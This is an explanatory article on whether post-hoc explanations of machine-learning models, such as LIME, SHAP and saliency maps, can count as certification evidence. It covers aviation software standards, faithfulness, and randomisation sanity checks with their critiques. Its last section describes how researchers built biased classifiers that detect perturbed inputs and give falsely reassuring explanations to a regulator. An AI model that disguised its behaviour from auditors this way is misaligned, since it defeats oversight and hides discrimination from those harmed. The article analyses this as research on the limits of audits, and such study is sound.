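# Can post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models serve as certification evidence?

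## What is a post-hoc explanation, and why would a certifier want one?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate procedure computes after training. The model itself gives only a number or a label, such as a score of 5 for a borrower or "runway" for an image. The procedure takes the trained model and one input and returns something a person can read, usually a score for each feature of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a loan file. Each score represents the feature's contribution to the output. Procedures that return these scores are called attribution methods. When the input is an image, software normally draws the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

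*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, to help people decide whether to trust a prediction and whether to deploy a model. A certifier also decides about deployment, because it is the body that approves an aircraft before it goes into service. It bases that decision on evidence from the applicant, the developer seeking approval. Certifiers have decades of experience with ordinary software but much less with software that contains a neural network. Some engineers now propose using post-hoc explanations to compensate for that limited experience.

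### How a certifier approves ordinary software

Aviation has one of the most explicit certification procedures. The American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly publish the standard DO-178C, which *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes as the primary document by which the American, European and Canadian authorities approve commercial airborne software. A safety assessment first assigns the software a level, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines which of the standard's objectives the applicant must meet. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, count 43 objectives for verification alone.

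Traceability means documented links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. Engineers start from requirements on the whole system, derive high-level requirements for the software, and refine those into low-level requirements, which must be concrete enough for a programmer to write the code with no further information. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the trace as typically a comment, typed by hand above a function, that gives the number of the requirement the function implements.

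Traceability links are useful because engineers can follow them in both directions. If they cannot trace a piece of code back to any requirement, the code may be superfluous or, worse, may add a function that nobody asked for. If a requirement has no code, somebody may have forgotten to implement it. As a further check, testers measure coverage by running the tests they derived from the requirements and looking for code that never ran, which may hide unintended behaviour. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reproduces one project's checklist, in which "High-level requirements are traceable to system requirements" is one of seven objectives for checking the requirements, with sixteen artifacts on file for that objective.

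### What a trained network does to the chain

A training algorithm produces a neural network's behaviour by adjusting a large set of numbers, the weights, until the outputs on the training data are good enough. No engineer chooses any individual weight to meet a requirement. The code that processes the weights is short and generic, mostly multiplications and additions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) ranks the weights as at least as important as this code.

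Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that in practice no one can map the values of the weights to particular functions, so a network cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives. An applicant can still meet the coverage objectives, but without showing anything about the weights, because a network's code has almost no branches. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked test input exercised 100% of the code. They also consider filing the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C allows, but reject the idea because the applicant would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the data. That is practical for a small table but not for a large network.

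Aravantinos and Diehl trace the problem to an earlier stage, the writing of low-level requirements. Suppose the software is required to recognise obstacles in an urban setting. If engineers could break that down into low-level requirements, they could program each one and would not need a network. They use deep learning when they cannot do this, so the low-level requirements never existed. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) instead attributes the problem to non-determinism, which seems not quite right, because a network with frozen weights ordinarily returns the same output for the same input. But it also quotes a better diagnosis from a study of neural networks for the European aviation regulator, that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The network meets its requirement on some percentage of images, and no particular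 weight is responsible for any particular success.

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to certify a network under the existing rules, but only at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure affects safety. This works because DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at that level, so certification doesn't require the missing link.

### Why an explanation looks like a repair

At higher assurance levels, something has to replace the link between requirements and code. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) observe that ordinary software never needed a separate explanation, because every line is already traced to a requirement. Trained models lack this traceability, and explainability might restore some of the lost confidence. The survey lists the designer, the authorities,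 the pilot and the accident investigator as people who could want an explanation.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare an explanation to a structural inspection, which examines why a structure holds up as well as whether it passed earlier tests. For example, test results show how often a runway detector finds the runway in the test images, but not whether it relies on the runway itself or on something that happened to accompany runways in the training data. If it relies on the latter, it may fail on an approach where the two don't appear together. A heat map that highlights the runway appears to show that the detector relies on the runway itself. The argument is strongest for rare and dangerous conditions, where there is little test data and a good score on common cases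 is weak evidence of performance. Vinuesa and colleagues also warn that explainability can be illusory, and that a heat map needs validation of its own before anyone treats it as a true explanation.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposed framework for Britain's National Health Service, holds that LIME and the related method SHAP enable traceability, though it treats their output as "corroborative rather than conclusive". This is not traceability in the DO-178C sense, where a trace runs from a requirement through the code to a test, and the full set of traces covers the whole program. An attribution links one output to the features of one input, and collecting more attributions does not link any of them to a requirement. If explanations are evidence at all, they resemble test results more than traces. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021)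 lists among its unsolved challenges how far certification needs explainability and how to measure confidence in an explanation.

### Five attribution methods

Here f is the model, x is the input, xᵢ is the value of its i-th feature, and φᵢ is the score the method gives that feature. Some methods measure attributions relative to a baseline x′, which is a reference input or set of inputs.

**Gradient.** The score is the slope of the output with respect to the feature:

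φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient with respect to feature i is the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed by a tiny amount and all other features stayed fixed. Many saliency maps show this quantity or its absolute value. Its weakness is that it is near zero where the model's response has levelled off, or saturated, even for a feature that matters a great deal.

**Gradient×Input.** This multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

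φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Even a feature with a large slope now gets a score of zero if its value is zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the scores add up to the change in output from an all-zero input only when the model is linear.

**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the score as

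φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients scores each feature along a straight line from a baseline x′, which for images might be an all-black picture, to the actual input x. The score for feature i is the average slope of the model's output f with respect to that feature along the line, multiplied by the feature's change from x′ to x. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 steps.

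**LIME.** This method needs no access to the model's insides. It makes many perturbed copies z of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model g, usually linear, to those outputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the quantity that g must minimise in this form:

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the perturbed copies. The weight πₓ(z) is larger for copies closer to x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features with non-zero coefficients. The coefficients of g are the scores. LIME uses rules of thumb for both the weight and the penalty.

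**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the others take reference values. Then, for d features,

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

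with the sum over every set S that leaves out feature i. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Switch the features from reference to actual values one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i's turn comes. Do this for every possible order and take the average. The scores add up to the output minus the average output. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets, which becomes infeasible beyond about twenty features, so most software estimates the scores, often by a weighted regression much like LIME's.

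Lundberg and Lee proved that for a given v, only one set of scores has certain desirable properties. The proof does not determine v, and Sarpong and Commey regard the choice of v as often the most consequential one. Replacing one feature while another keeps its value can produce an off-distribution input, one unlike any the model will receive in use, and the scores are then calculated partly from the model's outputs on such inputs.

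### One loan model, worked by hand

A lender scores borrowers with the model f = 2·income − 1·debt. One borrower has income 3 and debt 1, and the baseline is a reference borrower with income 1 and debt 1. The model outputs 5 for the borrower and 1 for the reference.

The slopes are 2 for income and −1 for debt everywhere, so the gradient is (2, −1). Multiplying it by the borrower's figures gives a Gradient×Input of (6, −1). For Integrated Gradients, income rises from 1 to 3, and multiplying that change by its slope of 2 gives 4. Debt doesn't change, so it gets 0.

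With the reference borrower as its baseline instead of the average, SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which income and debt can be switched. If income switches first, the output rises from 1 to 5, and switching debt then adds nothing because it is 1 for both borrowers. If debt switches first, the output doesn't change, and income then adds 4. SHAP therefore assigns 4 to income and 0 to debt. LIME agrees with the gradient if it perturbs the raw figures and its penalty doesn't remove debt. In that case it recovers the model itself, because the best linear fit to a linear model is that model.

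| Method | Income | Debt | Sum of scores | Question to which this is the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | no fixed meaning | How fast would the score move if one figure changed slightly? |
| Gradient×Input | 6 | −1 | 5, the output | How do the two terms make up this score, counting from zero? |
| Integrated Gradients, SHAP | 4 | 0 | 4, the output minus the baseline's output | Why does this borrower score higher than the reference borrower? |

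The arithmetic in the table is correct, but a reviewer who sees only the last row and reads the 0 as "the model ignores debt" would be wrong. The last row also depends on the choice of reference borrower. With one who has no debt, Integrated Gradients would give (4, −1).

In a more complex model, where features interact, the baseline can also change how credit is split between them. Sarpong and Commey take the product of two features, each equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second feature from a baseline of (1, 0).

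### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing them is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because the judge will act on it.

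They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to confirm the explanation would not have needed it. Showing that people work better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. They give the example of a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

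The loan model shows that a faithful explanation can also seem unconvincing. A credit officer who expects debt to count will find (2, −1) convincing and (4, 0) suspicious, although both are faithful once the reader knows what each one measures.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the model and so will misreport it on some inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that researchers still rely on stand-in measures that make different assumptions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds a minimum condition for any measure, which is that the explanation must be able to fail the check.

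### What evidence has to do

That condition is an instance of a general rule about evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, apply the rule to assurance cases, the structured arguments by which applicants in many industries justify a claim about a system. Evidence that fits the claim is not enough, they write; it must also discriminate between the claim and its negation. An observation E supports a claim C only if E is more probable when C is true than when C is false. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

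LR = P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certifier puts the odds that a runway detector relies on the runway at 1 to 4. The applicant shows heat maps that highlight the runway. If such maps appear for 90% of detectors that rely on the runway and 10% of those that don't, the ratio is 9 and the odds become 9 to 4. If they appear for 90% of both kinds, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4, however good the maps look.

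The logarithm of this ratio is the "weight of evidence" that the statistician I. J. Good proposed, and it is zero when the ratio is 1. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an applicant who has to show that a test oracle, the means of judging whether each test passed, is sound. The applicant offers an extensive validation against the previous version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby rate this evidence as worthless on its own, because some requirements have changed since then and the old validation has no bearing on those. In most cases they do not recommend putting numbers on such judgements, because rating each probability as low, medium or high is largely sufficient. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same test to advanced AI systems and cautions that strong belief in a claim after seeing the evidence may only reflect strong belief before it.

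For a post-hoc explanation, the ratio can fall to 1 through ambiguity, manipulation or indifference to the model.

The 0 for debt is ambiguous. Suppose the claim is that the lender's score falls as debt rises, and the evidence is the SHAP scores (4, 0). If we replace the model with 2·income + 5·debt, which rewards people for owing money, SHAP still gives (4, 0) for the same borrower and baseline, because debt is at its reference value and so gets 0 from any model. The scores are correct for both models, so they can't show whether the claim is true. The gradient with respect to debt differs between the two models. It is −1 for the original and 5 for the replacement. In a linear model, the gradient settles the claim for every borrower, but in a neural network it does so only near this one.

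Manipulation raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a bad model produces a reassuring explanation. An applicant who knows which explanation the certifier hopes to see can build a bad model that produces it, as Slack and colleagues did for LIME and SHAP with classifiers that decided by race alone. Once this is easy to do, a reassuring explanation is about as probable from a bad model as from a good one.

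An explanation can be insensitive to the model even when nobody intends to mislead. Some attribution methods return nearly the same picture whatever the model has learned, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing trained weights with random ones. An ambiguous score may still be useful evidence for a better-chosen claim, but an insensitive method can't provide useful evidence for any claim about what the model has learned, because the likelihood ratio is always close to 1.

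## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Some saliency maps do not depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found this with two randomisation tests, one that scrambles the trained weights, which hold what the network has learned, and one that scrambles the training labels. Researchers still use the tests to screen attribution methods but disagree about how much the results prove.

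### The methods and the networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, along with several methods designed for images, including SmoothGrad and GradCAM. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of an image with random noise added, to make the map less speckled. GradCAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that each show how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds up the grids and sets negative totals to zero, which produces a blurry heat map.

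Guided Backpropagation changes how software calculates the gradient. Most image networks pass their intermediate values through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. To calculate a gradient, software works backwards from the output, and at each ReLU it sets the gradient to zero wherever the ReLU's input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also sets it to zero wherever the gradient itself is negative. Its maps are much crisper than the plain gradient's. Guided GradCAM multiplies these maps by the GradCAM map to combine their fine detail with the rough location GradCAM gives.

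The largest network was Inception v3, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The right category was among its five best guesses 93.9% of the time. Adebayo and colleagues also trained two small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). One was convolutional, which means it slides small filters across the image, and the other was fully connected.

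### The weight test

In the cascading version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues gave the output layer new random weights and recomputed the maps, then did the same to the layer below, and so on down to the input, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers each map depended on.

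They compared maps with four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. One used the signed scores, where a negative score counts against the class, and the other used the absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures window by window, and the fourth compares the directions of local edges. When they compared real maps with pure noise, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

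When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the gradient and GradCAM maps changed. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was randomised. They also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. The maps from the trained network and from a copy with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who found the first convincing would also have found the second convincing.

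Results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input were mixed. On a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and similarity measures based on shape or absolute values stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Roughly the same pixels still had large scores, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become random.

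### The label test

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained each network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising the labels, and these networks did no better than guessing on new images. If a map shows how a network connects images to their correct labels, it should look very different for a network that has only memorised shuffled labels.

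The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, the signs changed but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst judging by eye could mistake these maps for legitimate ones. A heat map can therefore highlight the right object even when the network cannot classify new images.

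### Why the object stays visible

An edge detector is image-processing software that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, which was strongest for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. When they blanked out everything in an image except its edges and computed the maps again, the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps looked much the same. People usually expect a classifier to rely on an object's edges, so a viewer who sees them highlighted is likely to take this as confirmation that it does.

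For Gradient×Input, the cause is the multiplication. A handwritten digit in MNIST is white on a black background, and black pixels have the value 0. Their scores are therefore 0 whatever the gradient is, and only the pixels of the digit can get a score at all. If the gradient is random, the map is a picture of the digit in random signs, which is what the weight test found. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline behaves the same way, because it multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. For a linear model with weights w it returns exactly (x − x′)·w, so random weights give a noisy copy of the image. (Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of ½ here. It would break the completeness property, but it makes no difference to the argument.)

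Convolution also draws edges, even without the multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues take a network with a single 3×3 filter w, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at a pixel is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

where the sum runs over the nine positions around the pixel, and a is 1 where the filter's response is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. In a flat patch of sky the nine responses are all alike, so the gradient is either the sum of all nine weights or zero, and it has the same value across the whole patch. Near an edge some responses are positive and others negative, and the gradient takes a different value. The edge shows up in the map whether anyone trained the filter or not. This may be why SmoothGrad maps, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, turn into a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise when the weights go random.

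### Why some backpropagation methods do not depend on the later layers

Resemblance to an edge detector is only an observation, but Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a network with random weights.

Their proof starts with a network that has one layer of many random filters. Let y be a small patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter, and Vᵢ the weight with which that filter's response enters the class score. Up to scaling, the two methods assign to the patch

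Gradient: Σ Vᵢ · wᵢ, over the filters with wᵢ·y > 0

Guided Backpropagation: Σ max(Vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ, over the same filters

A filter responds positively to a patch only if it resembles the patch at least a little. The average of many such random filters is the patch itself, because their other features cancel out. In the plain gradient, Vᵢ is negative as often as positive, so the resemblance cancels out too and only noise is left. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative terms, so the resemblance remains, and the overlapping patches add up to the image. This does not depend on the class or on any learned weight. For the usual 3×3 filters on a colour image, on the order of a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

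Nie and colleagues extended the result to deeper random networks. They also tested a trained image classifier, VGG-16, on a photograph of a tabby cat. When they changed the class being explained, the gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

A wider family of methods has a related defect. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the score for one class and distributes it backwards through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. Several popular versions count only positive contributions. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) points out that each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and that a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which maps every starting vector to the same direction.

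An invented example shows how quickly the explanations for two classes can become alike. Suppose that each layer has two units, and that each unit passes 70% of its score to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other. For the class "cat" the scores at the top are (1, 0), and for "dog" they are (0, 1). One layer down they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), still clearly different. Five layers down they are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the two explanations are nearly the same. The map therefore contains almost no information about the top layers, which decide the class.

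Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images, using two large classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small network. LRP with its usual settings, Guided Backpropagation and five other methods of this kind produced maps that barely depended on the later layers. In one case the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Researchers had already used the same version of LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

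DeepLIFT was the only method of this kind that passed. It lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it works back from the model's output to its input. When Sixt and colleagues switched off that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. Their theory had predicted this failure, which makes the theory hard to dismiss as an after-the-fact explanation. The theory does not apply to the plain gradient, or to LIME and SHAP, which use only the model's outputs.

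The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* still says that Guided Backpropagation achieves "higher interpretability quality" because its visualisations are sharper. If Nie and colleagues are right, that sharpness comes from the input photograph.

### Objections to the tests

The first objections concerned Integrated Gradients. Two of its inventors, Sundararajan and Taly, replied in 2018 that the method passes the weight test if one compares signed scores instead of absolute values. The signed rank correlations that Adebayo and colleagues published agree with this. The reply helps an auditor who uses signed scores in a calculation, but it does much less for a reviewer who looks at a heat map, because people notice the map's shape, which does not change when the weights are randomized.

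Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the problem to the multiplication by the input. They removed this factor from Integrated Gradients and repeated the cascading test on an Inception network. The maps now looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half its value with the factor included. The factor hardly mattered on text. When they used BERT, a language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, the word scores became dissimilar after the first randomised layer with or without it. BERT receives each word as a long list of numbers with no visible structure, and the method adds up the scores over the list, so the multiplication's effect tends to cancel out. They advise computing the map both ways and comparing the results, which takes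 little extra work.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even an untrained network may well respond to the digit. Correct maps of the trained and untrained networks would then both highlight it. The maps would agree because of the task, and the attribution method may have nothing to do with it. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, could have the same effect.

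To separate the two explanations, they designed tasks for which the right map was known in advance. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the damaged pictures from the whole ones. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group of five categories, which it did with about 77% accuracy. In both tasks, the Guided Backpropagation map of the trained network differed clearly from that of a random network, and in the second it highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon. The plain gradient did equally well, so these tasks give no reason to prefer either method. Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that failing the test on one task doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to the weights on every task.

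That seems right, but it is a better defence of Guided Backpropagation than of any particular map. A certifier has to judge one system doing one task. If the applicant's test images all show a single runway in the middle of the frame, and an untrained network gives the same heat map as the trained detector, then the heat map is no evidence about the detector, however well the method does on other images. The likelihood ratio depends on both the method and the task, so a certifier would need the randomisation test run on the applicant's own network and images, not a published result for another network.

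### Whether the tests can rank methods

Many researchers went beyond pass or fail and treated the method whose map changed most as the best. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that this is a mistake. Several of them helped invent LRP, which does badly on the test, but their main argument is mathematical and easy to check. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, and two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero. A method that returned random noise would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, and this noise accounts for some of their good performance on the test.

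Their second argument is that the cascading test randomises layers from the output down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them cannot make the output depend on the lake, and a faithful map will leave it blank before and after. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores. A faithful map of that network ought to stay similar, but it ranks lower for doing so. This argument applies to partly random networks and is a weaker defence of a map that stays the same once every layer is random.

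Binder and colleagues compared the weight randomisation test with one that blurs the regions a map scores highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on the blurring test than the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking by weight randomisation. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a partly blurred photograph is itself an implausible input, which weakens the blurring test. The test may also favour maps that trace edges, since blurring the sharpest parts of a picture is likely to reduce most classifiers' confidence.

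Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. The first repair averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Gradient-based methods lost the most from this, and the largest gap between any two methods narrowed a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16. The second repair drops the similarity measure and asks how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

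q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the map from the trained network, ê is the map from the random one, and ξ is the entropy of a map's scores, which is low when most scores fall in a few narrow ranges and high when they spread out evenly. A positive q means that the random network's map has less structure than the trained network's.

With the second repair, Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and the order of the other methods also changed from one network to the next. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a method that returned random scores. It usually ranked near the bottom, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below it. They also rated the reliability of the tests on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of the repaired versions beat the original in all 16 settings, sometimes by as little as 0.001, and no version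 scored above 0.74.

Hedström and colleagues found that all ten real methods changed to some degree when the weights did, so all of them pass if any change counts. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 finding that Guided Backpropagation did not change at all. The order of randomisation may explain some of the difference, because Hedström and colleagues randomised from the input upwards, and Guided Backpropagation depends mostly on the lower layers. The rest may arise because neither study fixes how much change is enough for a pass.

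### Why a pass is not enough

Some developers cite passing the sanity checks as evidence in favor of their saliency methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a pass as part of the case for its own maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) adds a step to Gradient×Input and LRP that compares the scores for all the classes and sets some of them to zero, after which both methods pass. The paper says only that the step "possibly" improves the maps as well.

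A saliency map must depend on a network's weights to be faithful to what the network has learned, because a map that stays the same for every set of weights can't be correct for all of them. But this dependence is far from sufficient. A program could use the weights to seed a random-number generator and print the resulting noise as a heat map. Changing a single weight would change the whole picture, so the program would pass any version of the weight test that looks for change, even though its maps contain no information about which pixels matter. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should serve only as a yes-or-no check and can't separate two methods that both pass.

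Another reason for caution is that the test compares the wrong pair of models for certification. It compares a trained network with an untrained one, which nobody would submit for approval. A certifier needs to distinguish a detector that relies on the runway from one that relies on something that usually accompanies runways, when both are trained and accurate. The random-network tests that researchers now run on sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for interpreting the internals of language models, have the same limitation. Tests with planted faults come closer to what a certifier needs because they compare two trained models.

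If we randomise the loan model's weights to, say, 0.3 and −0.8, the SHAP scores change from (4, 0) to (0.6, 0), so SHAP passes the weight test. But the score for debt stays at 0 whatever weight the model gives it, so passing the test doesn't help a certifier who wants to know how the lender treats debt.

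## Can an explanation be falsified while the model keeps behaving the same way?

Yes, researchers have done it by changing the model, the input, or the sample of data from which the software calculates the scores, usually with little effect on the model's decisions in ordinary use. The randomisation tests do not protect against this. SHAP's scores do depend on the weights, but the applicant trains the weights and could train them to produce misleading scores.

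### Why LIME and SHAP are open to manipulation

LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction using the model's outputs for altered copies of the input. Many of these copies are unlike real data, such as a borrower with a combination of figures that no customer has. If the model behaves differently on these copies than on real inputs, the explanation's scores reflect behaviour that will never occur in use.

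Two versions of the loan model can give every customer the same score but have different SHAP explanations. If every customer of the lender owes exactly a third of their income, the original formula, 2·income − debt, gives the same scores as 5·debt. A customer with income 6 and debt 2 scores 10 under both, and a reference customer with income 3 and debt 1 scores 5 under both. But calculating SHAP scores also requires the outputs for income 6 with debt 1 and for income 3 with debt 2, and no customer has either combination. The original formula returns 11 and 4 for them, and the other formula returns 5 and 10. As a result, the SHAP scores for income and debt are (6, −1) under the original and (0, 5) under the other.

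Neither explanation is false here, since each describes its own formula correctly. The deception begins when a model applies one rule to real inputs and a different rule to the artificial ones. Slack and colleagues built models that made biased decisions about real people and unbiased ones about inputs that looked as if LIME or SHAP had generated them. The two kinds of input are easy to tell apart. When they plotted real criminal records together with LIME's altered copies, the copies were spread out very differently.

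### How well the disguise worked

Slack and colleagues imagined a regulator who can run a model but not look inside it, and who uses LIME or SHAP to decide whether to approve it. They used three datasets: the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, figures on 1,994 American communities and their crime rates, and records of 1,000 German loan applicants. For each, they took a classifier that decided by race alone or, for the German applicants, by gender alone. They paired it with a harmless rule for artificial inputs, which used one or two decoy features. The decoys were invented columns unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and the loan rate as a percentage of income in the third.

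They then generated explanations for the tenth of the records they had held out of training. The table shows the share of explanations in which the sensitive feature no longer ranked first, and the share of held-out cases on which the disguised model made the same prediction as the original biased one.

| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Match with original (LIME disguise) | Match with original (SHAP disguise) |
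|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | not tried | 100% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, the disguise changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0 and its score for the decoy from 0 to 0.42.

SHAP held up better with two decoys because its scores must add up to the output minus the average output. The innocent rule then depended on the combination of the two decoys, so neither could account for the output alone. In that situation SHAP tends to spread credit over several features, and race received enough credit to rank first in about 30% of cases.

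Even with one decoy, race still came first in 16% of the disguised model's SHAP explanations on the COMPAS data, or about 100 of the 617 held-out defendants. An auditor would notice this from the full set of explanations, but not from ten that the applicant had picked. A single explanation is weak evidence. If race never comes first in explanations of a race-blind model, then a SHAP explanation that puts another feature first is only 1/0.84, or about 1.2, times as probable from a race-blind model as from the disguised one. For LIME the ratio is exactly 1.

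The disguise depends on how reliably the model recognises artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of artificial inputs caught with the share of inputs flagged as artificial that really were, and is 1 for perfect recognition. Race kept appearing in LIME's explanations until the F1 score reached about 0.8, when LIME failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but race disappeared from its explanations altogether only when recognition was very accurate. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results, but it mostly reused the original code, so it confirms the calculations more than it independently tests the idea.

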